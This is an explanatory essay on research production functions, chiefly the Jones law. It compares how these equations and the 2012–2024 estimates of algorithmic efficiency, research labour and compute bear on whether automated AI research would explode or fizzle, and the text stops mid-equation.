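# Research production functions that fit past AI progress equally well but forecast different futures

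## What is a research production function, and what would make AI progress explode or fizzle?

A research production function is an equation that relates how fast a technology improves to how much research goes into it and how far it has already advanced. Economists wrote the first such equations to explain why national economies grow. AI forecasters now use them because AI systems do part of the research that produces the next AI systems, and the equations can be used to forecast the effects of that feedback loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that the loop could more than offset diminishing returns to research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less.

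Several equations fit past AI progress about equally well but forecast different futures. In one, the speed of software progress depends on research effort and on the level already reached, with no upper limit. A second equation multiplies that speed by one minus the fraction of some maximum level already reached, so progress slows as software nears the maximum. If the maximum is a hundred times the 2024 level, this factor reduces the speed of progress by 1% in 2024 and by about 0.1% two years earlier. Nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of software progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on the method, the scale of the model and what counts as software. Yet if AI systems take over the research, the first equation can imply that progress keeps accelerating,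 while the second implies that it slows and stops within a hundredfold improvement. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the general pattern, in which a term that starts out very small can later dominate the curve.

### Efficiency, effort and elasticity

Cunningham and colleagues measure software progress by algorithmic efficiency, written A, which they define as the inverse of the training compute (the computation used to build a model) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a model takes 900 hours to reach a certain test score, and a year later a better training recipe reaches the same score in 300 hours on the same machine, A has tripled. They report that the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

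This growth compounds, so it is easier to add up on a logarithmic scale, in e-folds. One e-fold is a multiplication by about 2.72, so a doubling is about 0.7 e-folds, a tripling 1.1, and a thousandfold rise 6.9. The GPT-2 figure comes to 6.6 e-folds, or a little over 0.9 a year.

Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one percent change in another. If output is proportional to the square root of input, the elasticity is 0.5, so one percent more input gives about half a percent more output, and four times the input gives twice the output. In any power function, the elasticity equals the exponent and is the same everywhere along the curve. Much of the disagreement over AI forecasts is about whether the real elasticities are constant in this way.

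Research effort, R, is the combined input to research from labour (L) and the compute that researchers use (K). Most forecasts treat it as a single number, which is convenient but somewhat dubious. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His model instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks, and both have to improve fast enough for progress to explode.

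### The Jones law of motion

Many growth models of the early 1990s implied that a larger research workforce brings permanently faster growth. The economist Charles Jones found this inconsistent with the history of the industrialised countries, and Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, proposed a modified model. Its central equation, in the notation now common in work on AI, is

growth rate of A = θ R^λ A^(−β)

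Here the growth rate is proportional, so that 1.1 means 1.1 e-folds a year, and θ is a constant that sets the scale. (Other papers write the same law for the absolute increase in A, with an exponent φ on the level; β is then 1 − φ.)

Lambda (λ) is the elasticity of the speed of progress with respect to effort at a given moment. When many people work at once, some duplicate each other's work or wait for one another, which economists call stepping on toes. With λ = 0.5, four times the effort gives twice the speed. Tadepalli and Ord both cap λ at 1, so doubling the effort at most doubles the speed. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) allows any positive value.

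Beta (β) measures how fast further improvements get harder to find. They get harder because each idea can be found only once, and people tend to find the easy ones early. With β = 0.5, every fourfold rise in A halves the growth rate that the same effort can produce. Computer chips are the standard example. Jones recounts that transistor density grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year for decades, but that by the end this took 18 times the research effort of the early 1970s. He puts β for chips at about 0.2. For the United States economy as a whole he gets roughly 3, assuming λ = 1, so ideas there get harder to find much faster.

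A research workforce of constant size therefore produces slower and slower growth. To keep the growth rate steady, effort has to rise just fast enough to offset the harder search, which means that λ times the growth rate of R must equal β times the growth rate of A. In the long run, each doubling of effort yields λ/β doublings of A. This ratio is the returns to research, r. With λ = 0.5 and β = 0.25, r is 2, so doubling effort at first only makes A grow faster, but eventually quadruples it.

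### Closing the loop

Now let AI systems do all the research, on a stock of compute c that does not grow. Better algorithms make each automated researcher cheaper to run, so the same chips can host more of them, and research effort becomes proportional to A. This is the software-only feedback loop. The derivation in Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* takes three lines:

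R = cA

growth rate of A = θ (cA)^λ A^(−β) = θ c^λ A^(λ−β)

The growth rate rises with A if and only if λ − β > 0, that is, r = λ/β > 1.

A one percent improvement in A adds one percent more researchers, which speeds up research by λ percent, but it also makes the next improvement harder, which slows research by β percent. If the gain is larger than the loss, growth speeds up as A rises and progress explodes. If the loss is larger, growth slows down and progress fizzles. If the two are equal (r = 1), growth stays exponential, a case that Epoch AI, a research organisation, calls a knife-edge.

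Full automation is therefore not enough to guarantee an intelligence explosion. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off. Cunningham and colleagues argue that it might not, if ideas become harder to find or part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

Chan and colleagues work through an explosive case. They take λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of published estimates for three fields of AI research, and start with A doubling every 4.5 months. This λ is above Tadepalli's and Ord's cap of 1, which is one reason to read the numbers as an illustration. Each doubling of A multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the two exponents were swapped, each doubling would take longer than the last.

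| λ | β | r | 1st doubling of A | 9th doubling | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | 0.5 months | 17 months |
| 1.01 | 1.01 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 1.01 | 1.40 | 0.72 | 4.5 months | 39 months | 12.5 years |

All three cases start at the same speed, and nine doublings amount to a 512-fold improvement in each. In the explosive case, the doubling times shrink so quickly that even infinitely many of them add up to only 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinity literally; the usual view is that some other limit takes over first, perhaps after many orders of magnitude of improvement. In a fizzle, A still passes every level eventually, but at longer and longer intervals.

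The argument depends mostly on the step R = cA, which is open to question. Chan and colleagues distinguish two readings of A. If A measures how efficiently a model runs, doubling A doubles the number of automated researchers. But the definition above and the existing estimates of r concern the compute needed to train a model. Greater training efficiency gives a more capable system for the same training compute, and the formula holds only if the effective number of researchers rises in proportion to that gain in capability. Chan and colleagues call this assumption "potentially questionable", and there is little evidence on it either way.

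Holding compute fixed understates the case for an explosion, since more chips would mean more AI researchers. Compute is held fixed because developers can use better software in research almost at once, while new hardware takes years of manufacturing and construction. Epoch AI notes, however, that the model leaves out the compute that experiments need, so it may overstate the case for an explosion.

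The threshold also applies only when the loop is closed, meaning that the technology can do the research that improves it. With λ = 1 and β = 0.2, r for computer chips would be 5, far above 1, yet chip progress held steady for decades. Better chips improved chip designers' tools but did not replace the designers.

### Why a thousandfold rise in labour

The number of researchers could jump as soon as AI systems can do research. A human researcher takes decades to raise and train, but a copy of an automated one needs only the compute to run it and starts with everything the original knows.

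Chan and colleagues estimate how much AI could expand the research workforce. They estimate that OpenAI alone has enough compute for running models to generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) a day. On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million with a tenfold margin either way. Leading companies employ thousands of researchers today. For a company with two thousand, the low end of the range would be a thousandfold increase.

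This count is crude because it is based on the assumptions that the company uses all of its compute for running models on research, with none for customers, and that expert-level systems will need about as much compute to run as today's. A factor of a thousand is near the cautious end of the estimate, so it is a reasonable round number for testing equations.

The thousandfold test raises research labour by a factor of 1,000 at the end of the record while holding compute fixed, and nothing comparable has happened in the history of AI research. In a stylised version of the shared record for 2012–2024, A grew by 1.1 e-folds a year, research labour by 0.9 and research compute by 1.3. Labour did grow more than a thousandfold over those twelve years, but a thousandfold rise took nearly eight years, during which compute grew some 20,000-fold.

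The historical record contains no direct evidence of what labour would achieve without the extra chips. Chan and colleagues suspect that some of the progress credited to software happened only because compute was also growing, in which case r at fixed compute would be lower than the historical estimates suggest. They add that economists have tested these models mainly against growth of a few percent a year. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds it implausible that each doubling of researchers would keep speeding up progress by the same proportion, no matter how many there already are.

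Four families of equation fit the record and extend it in different ways:

- A power law with constant exponents is the Jones law with the same λ and β at every level of A and every size of workforce, so that under the software-only loop an r above 1 stays above 1.
- In forms with level-dependent exponents, r changes as A rises, and progress can start on one side of the threshold and finish on the other.
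- Forms with a ceiling or a speed limit, of which the logistic curve is the best known, bring growth towards zero as A nears a maximum, or cap how fast A can grow however large the workforce.
- CES forms (for "constant elasticity of substitution") build R from labour and compute that replace each other imperfectly, and where the two are poor substitutes, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, find that the software-only loop explodes only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find.

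## What do the 2012–2024 records of AI research actually measure?

Comparing the four forms with history requires data on efficiency, labour and compute over the same years. AI companies do not publish these data, so researchers infer efficiency from test scores, and research effort from publication counts, staff numbers and budgets. This usually yields one average growth rate for a whole period.

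### Efficiency as an average rate

Most later work starts from an estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected more than 400 language models but could use only the 231 with a known test score, publication date, number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and amount of training text. The scores measure how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles and in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text.

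A newer model may score better because its design is better or because its developers spent more on it. To separate the two, Ho and colleagues started from a scaling law, an equation in which a model's prediction error falls as a power function of its parameters and of its training data. They assumed that each year multiplies the effective number of parameters by one constant and the effective amount of data by another, so a 2020 model with a billion parameters counts as a 2019 model with somewhat more than a billion. They then found the two constants that best account for newer models outperforming older ones of the same size. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the growth rates set by the two constants add up to the growth rate of A.

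By this method, the compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months, so A grew 2.7-fold a year, or 1.0 e-folds. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which corresponds to growth of more than sixfold a year at the fast end and 1.8-fold at the slow end. Later authors usually round the central figure to threefold a year, or 1.1 e-folds. When Ho and colleagues pooled their ten best-performing versions of the equation, the median halving time was similar, at 7.8 months, but the interval widened to 1.5–17.6 months.

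Ho and colleagues assumed that the yearly bonus is constant, so they estimated the slope of a straight line for A instead of a separate value for each year. As a check, they let the slope change once, at the start of some year between 2016 and 2020. Estimated progress was faster after the cut-off in every case, but much faster only when the cut-off was 2017. They saw no strong evidence of a drastic speed-up, and added that their test was too weak to rule out smaller changes. They also tried versions in which the scaling exponents drift over time. These explained 88–91% of the variation in held-out scores, against 91% for the preferred version.

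A record with a constant growth rate lacks most of the evidence needed to estimate β, which is a serious loss when fitting a research production function.

The estimate has other weaknesses, most of which Ho and colleagues list. Test scores from before 2017 are scarce. Developers adopted better methods and larger budgets at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate. The estimate also covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out later gains from fine-tuning or from prompting a model to reason step by step. Extending the rate over 2014–2023 implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency, but Ho and colleagues found no gain of even 10,000-fold directly in their data. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for the overlap between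 scale and measured efficiency may shrink the total about tenfold. Over nine years, that would lower the rate from 1.1 e-folds a year to about 0.85.

### Progress that depends on the scale of training

Gundlach and colleagues also tested how much of the 22,000-fold gain they could reproduce. They took a small modern language model, swapped its components one at a time for older versions, and measured how much extra compute each swap required. Most components reduced compute by less than a factor of two. They then compared the modern model with an LSTM, a type of network used for language before the transformer, the design behind today's models. All the changes together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the individual reductions would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with published estimates for better training data and other changes they could not test,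 the total stayed below 100.

Most of the remaining gain appears only in larger models. The modern transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a lenient error threshold to 29-fold at a stricter one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch from LSTMs to early transformers alone. In an example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, one algorithm doubles efficiency in a training run of about 10^15 operations and raises it a thousandfold at 10^25.

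Gundlach and colleagues add a corrected rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and training data (a factor of 3.7) and the changes that help equally at every scale (2.6), which brings the total to about 3,360 for 2012–2023, or 2.1-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same work for rates of 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. All these estimates are uncertain, because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and a small error in a measured slope becomes a large error at 2023 budgets. The total also falls short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, which could come from better data, a long tail of small innovations or errors in the slopes.

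Measured efficiency growth also depends on the choice of reference model. Gundlach and colleagues consider a sequence of increasingly large transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network at a time. The efficiency of this sequence grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because its advantage over them stays at a factor of two.

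The compute used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year over this period. Much of what looks like steady algorithmic progress may therefore come from applying a few inventions with ever more compute. If so, A is not purely an output of research, since more training compute would raise it even without new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues object that researchers may have looked for methods that work at large scale because budgets were growing, and might find methods suited to small runs if budgets stopped growing.

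### Later estimates

The estimates published since 2024 mostly cover what Cunningham and colleagues call the entire stack, which includes gains made after pre-training. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), a research note by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, estimates that algorithms improved about 3.5-fold a year. They infer this rate from the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, which doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2025. They assume that this length depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve in proportion to a power of the compute used for experiments. The estimate is a poor guide for choosing among research production functions because it was derived by assuming one of them.

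The high end of the range is a tenfold yearly gain for the entire stack. Cunningham and colleagues take this figure from *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter essay by Anson Ho, who was also the lead author of the threefold estimate.

Several other figures are close to the original one. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in 2026, lists Ho and colleagues' eight-month halving time alongside a guess of about fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and a threefold rate that other researchers derived from the falling prices of open models. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the first figure is for the compute needed to predict text, the second is an insider's guess, and the third is for the price of using a finished model.

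*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a much higher estimate. It is based on the least training compute that any model has needed to reach a given level on a broad index of capabilities, which halves about every two months. But repeating what others have already achieved is easier than doing it first, so a catch-up rate is a doubtful measure of how fast research effort moves the frontier.

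### Papers, authors, staff and chips

Research inputs are measured less well than outputs. For computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and two kinds of mathematical solver, Epoch AI measured research effort by counting how many different people published relevant work. In 2025 Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill extended this approach to language models by counting papers on language processing and deep learning. Counting papers gives more weight to productive researchers, but it misses compute and everyone who trains models without publishing.

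A count of language papers also misses spillovers, meaning ideas that arrive from neighbouring fields. Transformers, for example, rely on residual connections, which let a signal skip past layers of the network and owe much to computer vision research. Adding all vision papers to the count would bring in much research that never helped language models.

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, discuss the same dilemma for chess programs. One could reasonably count either the people working on the leading chess engines or everyone working on game-playing programs. In a young field the narrow count often grows much faster because it starts from a lower base, and a faster-growing input makes research look less productive. The data may not settle which measure to use, because Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of effort significantly improves the fit over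 an equation with λ = 0, in which effort has no influence.

Another approach uses data from individual laboratories. Ho and Whitfill estimated that after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, its compute spending grew by 1.3 e-folds a year (3.7-fold) and its staff by 0.85 (2.3-fold). They compared these rates with efficiency growth of 1.1 e-folds a year. OpenAI's 2024 budget included $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute made up 59% of the two combined. Counting only research staff, adding the value of employees' equity and including more kinds of research spending gives a share of about 75%. Ho and Whitfill used the average, 67%.

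These figures leave out everything OpenAI learned from universities and rival companies. Academic staff and compute probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would lower the growth of R and raise the estimate of r. But outside ideas may count for less, because nobody knows whether they work at frontier scale until a large laboratory tries them.

The compute figure is in dollars, and Cunningham and colleagues note that compute gets cheaper quickly while wages do not. The amount of computation therefore probably grew by more than 1.3 e-folds a year. The staff figure includes everyone at the company, even people who do no research.

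*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* has a longer record, with 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Whitfill and Wu had to fill many gaps in it. They took staff numbers from PitchBook, a business database that does not separate researchers from other employees, and some wages from job advertisements and salary websites. For research compute, they used a news report that OpenAI spent one dollar on it in 2024 for every three on training, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Research compute therefore grows exactly as fast as training compute in their data, whether or not it did in reality.

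The ratio is doubtful. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The two figures differ partly because the estimate counts any training that did not directly shape a released product as an experiment.

It is reasonable to treat research labour as human at least through 2024. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI systems contributed no research labour before 2025, though they regard 2024 as borderline and checked their results with that year excluded.

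### From two growth rates to r

Taking logarithms of the Jones law and following it through time gives

yearly change in ln(growth rate of A) = λ × (growth rate of R) − β × (growth rate of A)

If A grows at a constant rate, the left side is zero, and the equation rearranges to

r = λ/β = (growth rate of A) / (growth rate of R)

The growth-ratio identity is the simplest way to estimate the returns to research. Erdil and colleagues consider it good only for rough estimates. It gives the ratio of λ to β but neither value separately.

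The growth rate of R still has to be estimated from the growth rates of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues average the two, weighting each input by its share of research spending. They reason that if an extra dollar of compute added more to research than an extra dollar of salaries, a company would move money into compute until the two were equal. The elasticity of R with respect to each input would then equal that input's share of spending. If a company chooses its inputs badly, the shares reflect only what its managers believe about the elasticities.

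With Ho and Whitfill's figures, R grows by 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85, or about 1.15 e-folds a year, so r is 1.1 / 1.15, or about 0.95. The compute share has little effect on r because the two inputs grow at fairly similar rates. A share of 59% gives 0.99 and a share of 75% gives 0.93. The estimate of A affects r far more, as the table shows for the same research effort.

| Estimate of software progress | Growth of A a year | In e-folds | Implied r |
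|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale (as quoted by Cunningham and colleagues) | 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to 2023 budgets | 2.1-fold | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Ho and colleagues, 8.4-month halving | 2.7-fold | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5-fold | 1.25 | 1.09 |
| Epoch AI's newsletter essay, entire stack | 10-fold | 2.30 | 2.00 |

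The rows cover different periods and kinds of progress, so the right-hand column is only a sensitivity test. Its values still fall on both sides of 1, the threshold between explosion and fizzle.

The identity also fails when growth is not steady. Suppose the growth rate of A rose evenly from 0.9 to 1.3 e-folds per year over twelve years. The test by Ho and colleagues could not reliably detect a change that gradual. The growth ratio would then understate r by about 0.05 if β were 0.5, and by about 0.26 if β were 0.1. The size of the error depends on β, which cannot be estimated from the ratio.

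### One data point

Computer chess avoids most of these problems. The developers of Stockfish, an open-source chess engine, estimate how much each improvement adds to its playing strength, and Epoch AI converted those gains into equivalent computing time. Volunteers test proposed changes, and the number of tests provides a matching series for research effort. The efficiency series runs from 2013 to 2024 and includes a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks. Because effort and efficiency both vary over time, a researcher can check whether they move together as the Jones law predicts.

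Nothing comparable exists for the other fields Epoch AI studied. For each, it had one average growth rate of efficiency and the author counts. It started with a prior, a wide spread of possible parameter values, and gave more weight to the values that reproduced the average rate. Epoch AI describes this as "performing a Bayesian update with a single data point" and acknowledges that this method can't test goodness of fit. Ho and Whitfill used the same method for language models.

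Almost any equation with an adjustable constant, even a badly wrong one, can match a single observation exactly. In the Jones law, adjusting θ is enough, since for any choice of λ and β some value of θ yields the observed average growth rate. The prior therefore has a large influence on the estimates of r, which differ by field and have ranges that include values on both sides of 1.

### The shared record

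The shared record, the stylised history on which all the forms are compared, has three constant growth rates.

| Quantity | E-folds a year | Yearly growth | Growth over 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency (A) | 1.1 | 3.0-fold | 540,000-fold |
| Research labour (L) | 0.9 | 2.5-fold | 49,000-fold |
| Research compute (K) | 1.3 | 3.7-fold | 6 million-fold |

A is assumed to grow threefold a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI and Cunningham and colleagues used in their calibration. This is slightly above the central estimate of Ho and colleagues and slightly below the 3.5-fold estimate for the entire stack. Over twelve years, it gives a far larger total than the 3,360-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for in eleven.

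OpenAI's compute spending grew by 1.3 e-folds a year. That rate lies between two other measures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. The world's stock of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold a year (1.2 e-folds), and the training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010 (1.4 to 1.6 e-folds). The training figure covers all of 2012–2024, but it is for training rather than research.

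The rate for labour has the weakest support. It is close to OpenAI's 0.85 and in the middle of the two- to threefold yearly growth in total staff that Cunningham and colleagues report for leading laboratories, but those estimates cover only 2022 to 2025, when the companies were expanding very quickly. A 49,000-fold increase would mean that a laboratory with 5,000 employees in 2024 had a tenth of an employee in 2012. Research labour must have grown more slowly over the full period, especially if academics are included.

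With compute weighted at two thirds, research effort in the shared record grows by 1.17 e-folds a year, so the growth ratio is 0.94. If labour had grown by 0.5 e-folds a year instead of 0.9, with everything else unchanged, the ratio would rise to 1.06.

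## What does a power law with constant exponents assume?

In the shared record, algorithmic efficiency grows 0.94 times as fast as research effort. To forecast from that ratio, we have to assume how λ and β behave outside the record. The simplest assumption is that they never change, so the Jones law has the same exponents for a small team in 2012 as for a million automated researchers.

A constant β means that, under constant effort, each doubling of A takes 2^β times as long as the one before. With β = 0.25, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, whether A is rising from 1 to 2 or from one million to two million. To keep the doubling time constant, effort must grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) with each doubling of A, which is 41% more effort if r is 2 and four times as much if r is 0.5.

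The forecasts assume that β stays constant far beyond the data. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers a case in which software alone delivers about six years of progress at the recent pace, which it equates with a million-fold rise in effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency). The shared record covers a 540,000-fold rise in A, so a forecast of this kind extrapolates over a further rise at least as large as the one on record.

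### Solving the equation

When effort is constant, the law has an exact solution. Erdil and colleagues derive it by moving every A to one side and integrating over time:

A(t)^β − A(0)^β = βθR^λ t

If g is the growth rate at the start, this becomes

A(t) = A(0) × (1 + βgt)^(1/β)

A rises without limit, but its growth rate falls to half its initial value after 1/(βg) years and to a third after 2/(βg) years. With g = 1.1 from the shared record and β = 0.25, the growth rate halves in 3.6 years. Over ten years A rises about 200-fold, compared with 60,000-fold if the growth rate had stayed constant.

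In the software-only loop, effort is proportional to A, and the same steps give

A(t) = A(0) × (1 − (λ − β)gt)^(−1/(λ − β))

If λ is greater than β, the first bracket shrinks to zero, and A reaches infinity at

t = 1 / ((λ − β)g)

This date is a vertical asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never crosses. With λ = 1, β = 0.5 and g = 1.1, it is at 1.8 years. If λ is smaller than β, the bracket grows instead, and A follows the constant-effort solution with β − λ in place of β.

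Close to the threshold, explosion and fizzle look similar for years. With λ = 1 and g = 1.1 again, the asymptote is 19 years away if r is 1.05, and the growth rate takes 17 years to halve if r is 0.95. After two years, A has risen about tenfold in the first case and eightfold in the second.

### Estimates of r

The law has three unknown constants, θ, λ and β, so fitting it takes at least four measurements of A, and more if the model allows for random noise. Only two of the records that Erdil and colleagues studied have enough measurements, those for the chess engine Stockfish and the United States economy.

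| Field | Period | Data on A | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 2013–2024 | 255 measurements | 0.83 | standard error 0.15 |
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | doubled every 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | doubled every 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | doubled every 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | doubled every 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
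| US economy | 1948–2014 | yearly series | 0.25 | standard error 0.06 |

The ranges are 90% intervals. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under linear constraints.

The Stockfish estimate uses maximum likelihood, which picks the constants that make the observed series most probable. A random term in the model allows sudden jumps like the one in 2020. The best fit has λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48. The threshold of 1 is a little more than one standard error above the estimate of r, so the data do not rule out an explosive value. Epoch AI gives this estimate more weight than its other software figures and treats it as weak evidence against an explosion.

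Effort seems to matter in chess. A version of the law with λ = 0 fits significantly worse (p = 0.004), and when Erdil and colleagues fitted both versions to the first 80% of the data, the version with effort predicted the rest slightly better. They warn that volunteers may run more tests when progress looks promising, in which case progress partly determines the number of tests. Effort here is measured in tests, not people, so we can infer little from the estimate about what extra researchers would achieve with the same testing capacity.

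Chess also shows that the growth ratio can be a very poor estimate of r. Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and its tests grew 23%, a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted r. Under the fitted law, 23% annual growth in tests can sustain efficiency growth of only about 19% a year, so Stockfish was still improving much faster than its long-run pace.

Under the Jones law, when progress is near its long-run pace, the remaining gap shrinks at a yearly rate of λ times the growth rate of effort. For Stockfish that rate is 0.39 × 0.23, or 0.09, so the gap takes about eight years to halve, and an eleven-year record is too short for it to close. In the shared record, effort grows by 1.17 e-folds a year, so with λ = 0.5 the gap would halve in little more than a year. The ratio of 0.94 is therefore less likely to be wrong by a factor of three, unless λ is very small or effort grew much less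 steadily than assumed.

The estimates for the other four software fields each combine one average growth rate with a prior. The prior for r was very wide, with a median of 1 and a 90% interval from 0.03 to 37.5. A single observation narrowed it a great deal, mostly by pulling r towards the growth ratio. The median estimate of r is 1.44 in computer vision, where the ratio is 1.45, and 1.58 in reinforcement learning, where the ratio is 1.66. These estimates therefore share most of the ratio's weaknesses.

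All four medians exceed 1, but Epoch AI calls this statistically insignificant. The interval for SAT solvers lies entirely above 1, but it rests on little evidence. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining a statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware. The figures for vision and reinforcement learning have a different problem, since they measure how efficiently a system learns rather than how efficiently it runs.

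For language models, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate from paper counts was above 1 and higher than those for vision and reinforcement learning, again with wide uncertainty. Their estimate from OpenAI figures was about 0.95, so the choice between two imperfect measures is enough to move the estimate from above 1 to below it.

Forethought's 2025 paper on automated AI research, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, and *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* both rely heavily on Epoch AI's estimates. Agreement among these works is mostly not independent evidence, because they use the same measurements.

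Returns for the whole US economy are much lower. A is measured there as total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. It grew 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research inputs grew 5.15%. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated r at 0.32 from these data, and Erdil and colleagues got 0.25 with their own method. At those values, each doubling of productivity takes roughly 9 to 16 times as much research effort.

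Even this estimate assumes that research speeds progress. When Erdil and colleagues refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, λ was negative in six, which would mean that more research slows progress. The standard error of 0.06 excludes those six cases. They conclude that the data give only weak evidence that measured research effort influenced productivity at all.

### Why λ and β matter separately

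The ratio r determines whether the loop explodes, but the speed also depends on the size of the exponents. Since β = λ/r, the difference in the asymptote formula can be written

λ − β = λ(1 − 1/r)

The sign depends only on r. For a given r, halving λ halves the difference and so doubles the time to the asymptote. A smaller λ also weakens the immediate effect of any jump in effort. The table compares two laws with r = 2, both starting from growth of 1.1 e-folds a year.

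| | λ = 1, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run outcome | explosion | explosion |
| Time to asymptote, no jump in effort | 1.8 years | 3.6 years |
| Growth rate after a tenfold jump in effort | 11 | 3.5 |
| Time to asymptote after the jump | 2.2 months | 14 months |

A forecaster who knew r exactly would still not know whether to expect the asymptote in two months or in more than a year.

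In a fizzle, λ also sets the timing. Suppose r is 0.5 and automation raises effort tenfold. Growth jumps and then declines, and by the time it returns to its old pace, A has risen tenfold, whatever λ is. That rise takes 10 months if λ = 1 and 15 months if λ = 0.5.

The total gain depends on r alone, and it becomes very large as r approaches 1. With the exponents fitted to Stockfish, the same tenfold jump raises A about 46,000-fold over the 6.4 years it takes growth to return to its old pace. Without the jump and the loop, steady growth would have raised A about 1,200-fold in that time. So even a fizzle can bring a long period of unusually fast progress.

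Historical data determine the ratio of λ and β much more precisely than their individual values, because effort and efficiency tend to rise together. As a rule of thumb for how much information remains, Erdil and colleagues multiply the number of observations by one minus the squared correlation between the two series on a log scale. In the US data the correlation is 0.974, so 66 yearly observations are worth about three. In the shared record both series grow at exactly constant rates, so the correlation is 1 and the record can't separate the exponents.

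For computer vision, the 90% interval for β runs from 0.22 to 4.05 and that for λ from 0.29 to 6.02, so the top of each interval is roughly twenty times the bottom. For their ratio r, the top is only three times the bottom. The median λ also exceeds 1 in all four software fields without detailed data. Ho and Whitfill consider this unrealistic and hope that the ratio is still about right.

### No limit on parallel work

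Ho and Whitfill also object that the term R^λ has no upper bound, so with enough researchers the law allows any amount of progress in any length of time. They find it implausible that any number of brilliant researchers could make unlimited progress in five minutes, since experiments take time to run and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

In the exact solution, moving from one level of A to another requires a fixed total of R^λ over time, for any β. Doing a year's research in one day therefore requires R^λ to be 365 times as large. With λ = 1, this takes 365 times as many researchers, and with λ = 0.5 about 133,000 times as many. Doing it in five minutes takes about 105,000 times as many with λ = 1. A smaller λ raises the number of researchers needed, but in this model enough researchers can always achieve the speed-up.

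The objection matters a great deal for the thousandfold test, though little for the historical record. Trammell's alternative equation addresses it by making the usefulness of extra effort depend on the current level of A.

### Effort as a logarithm

A simpler way to weaken the effect of a huge workforce is to use the logarithm of effort:

growth rate of A = θ ln(R)

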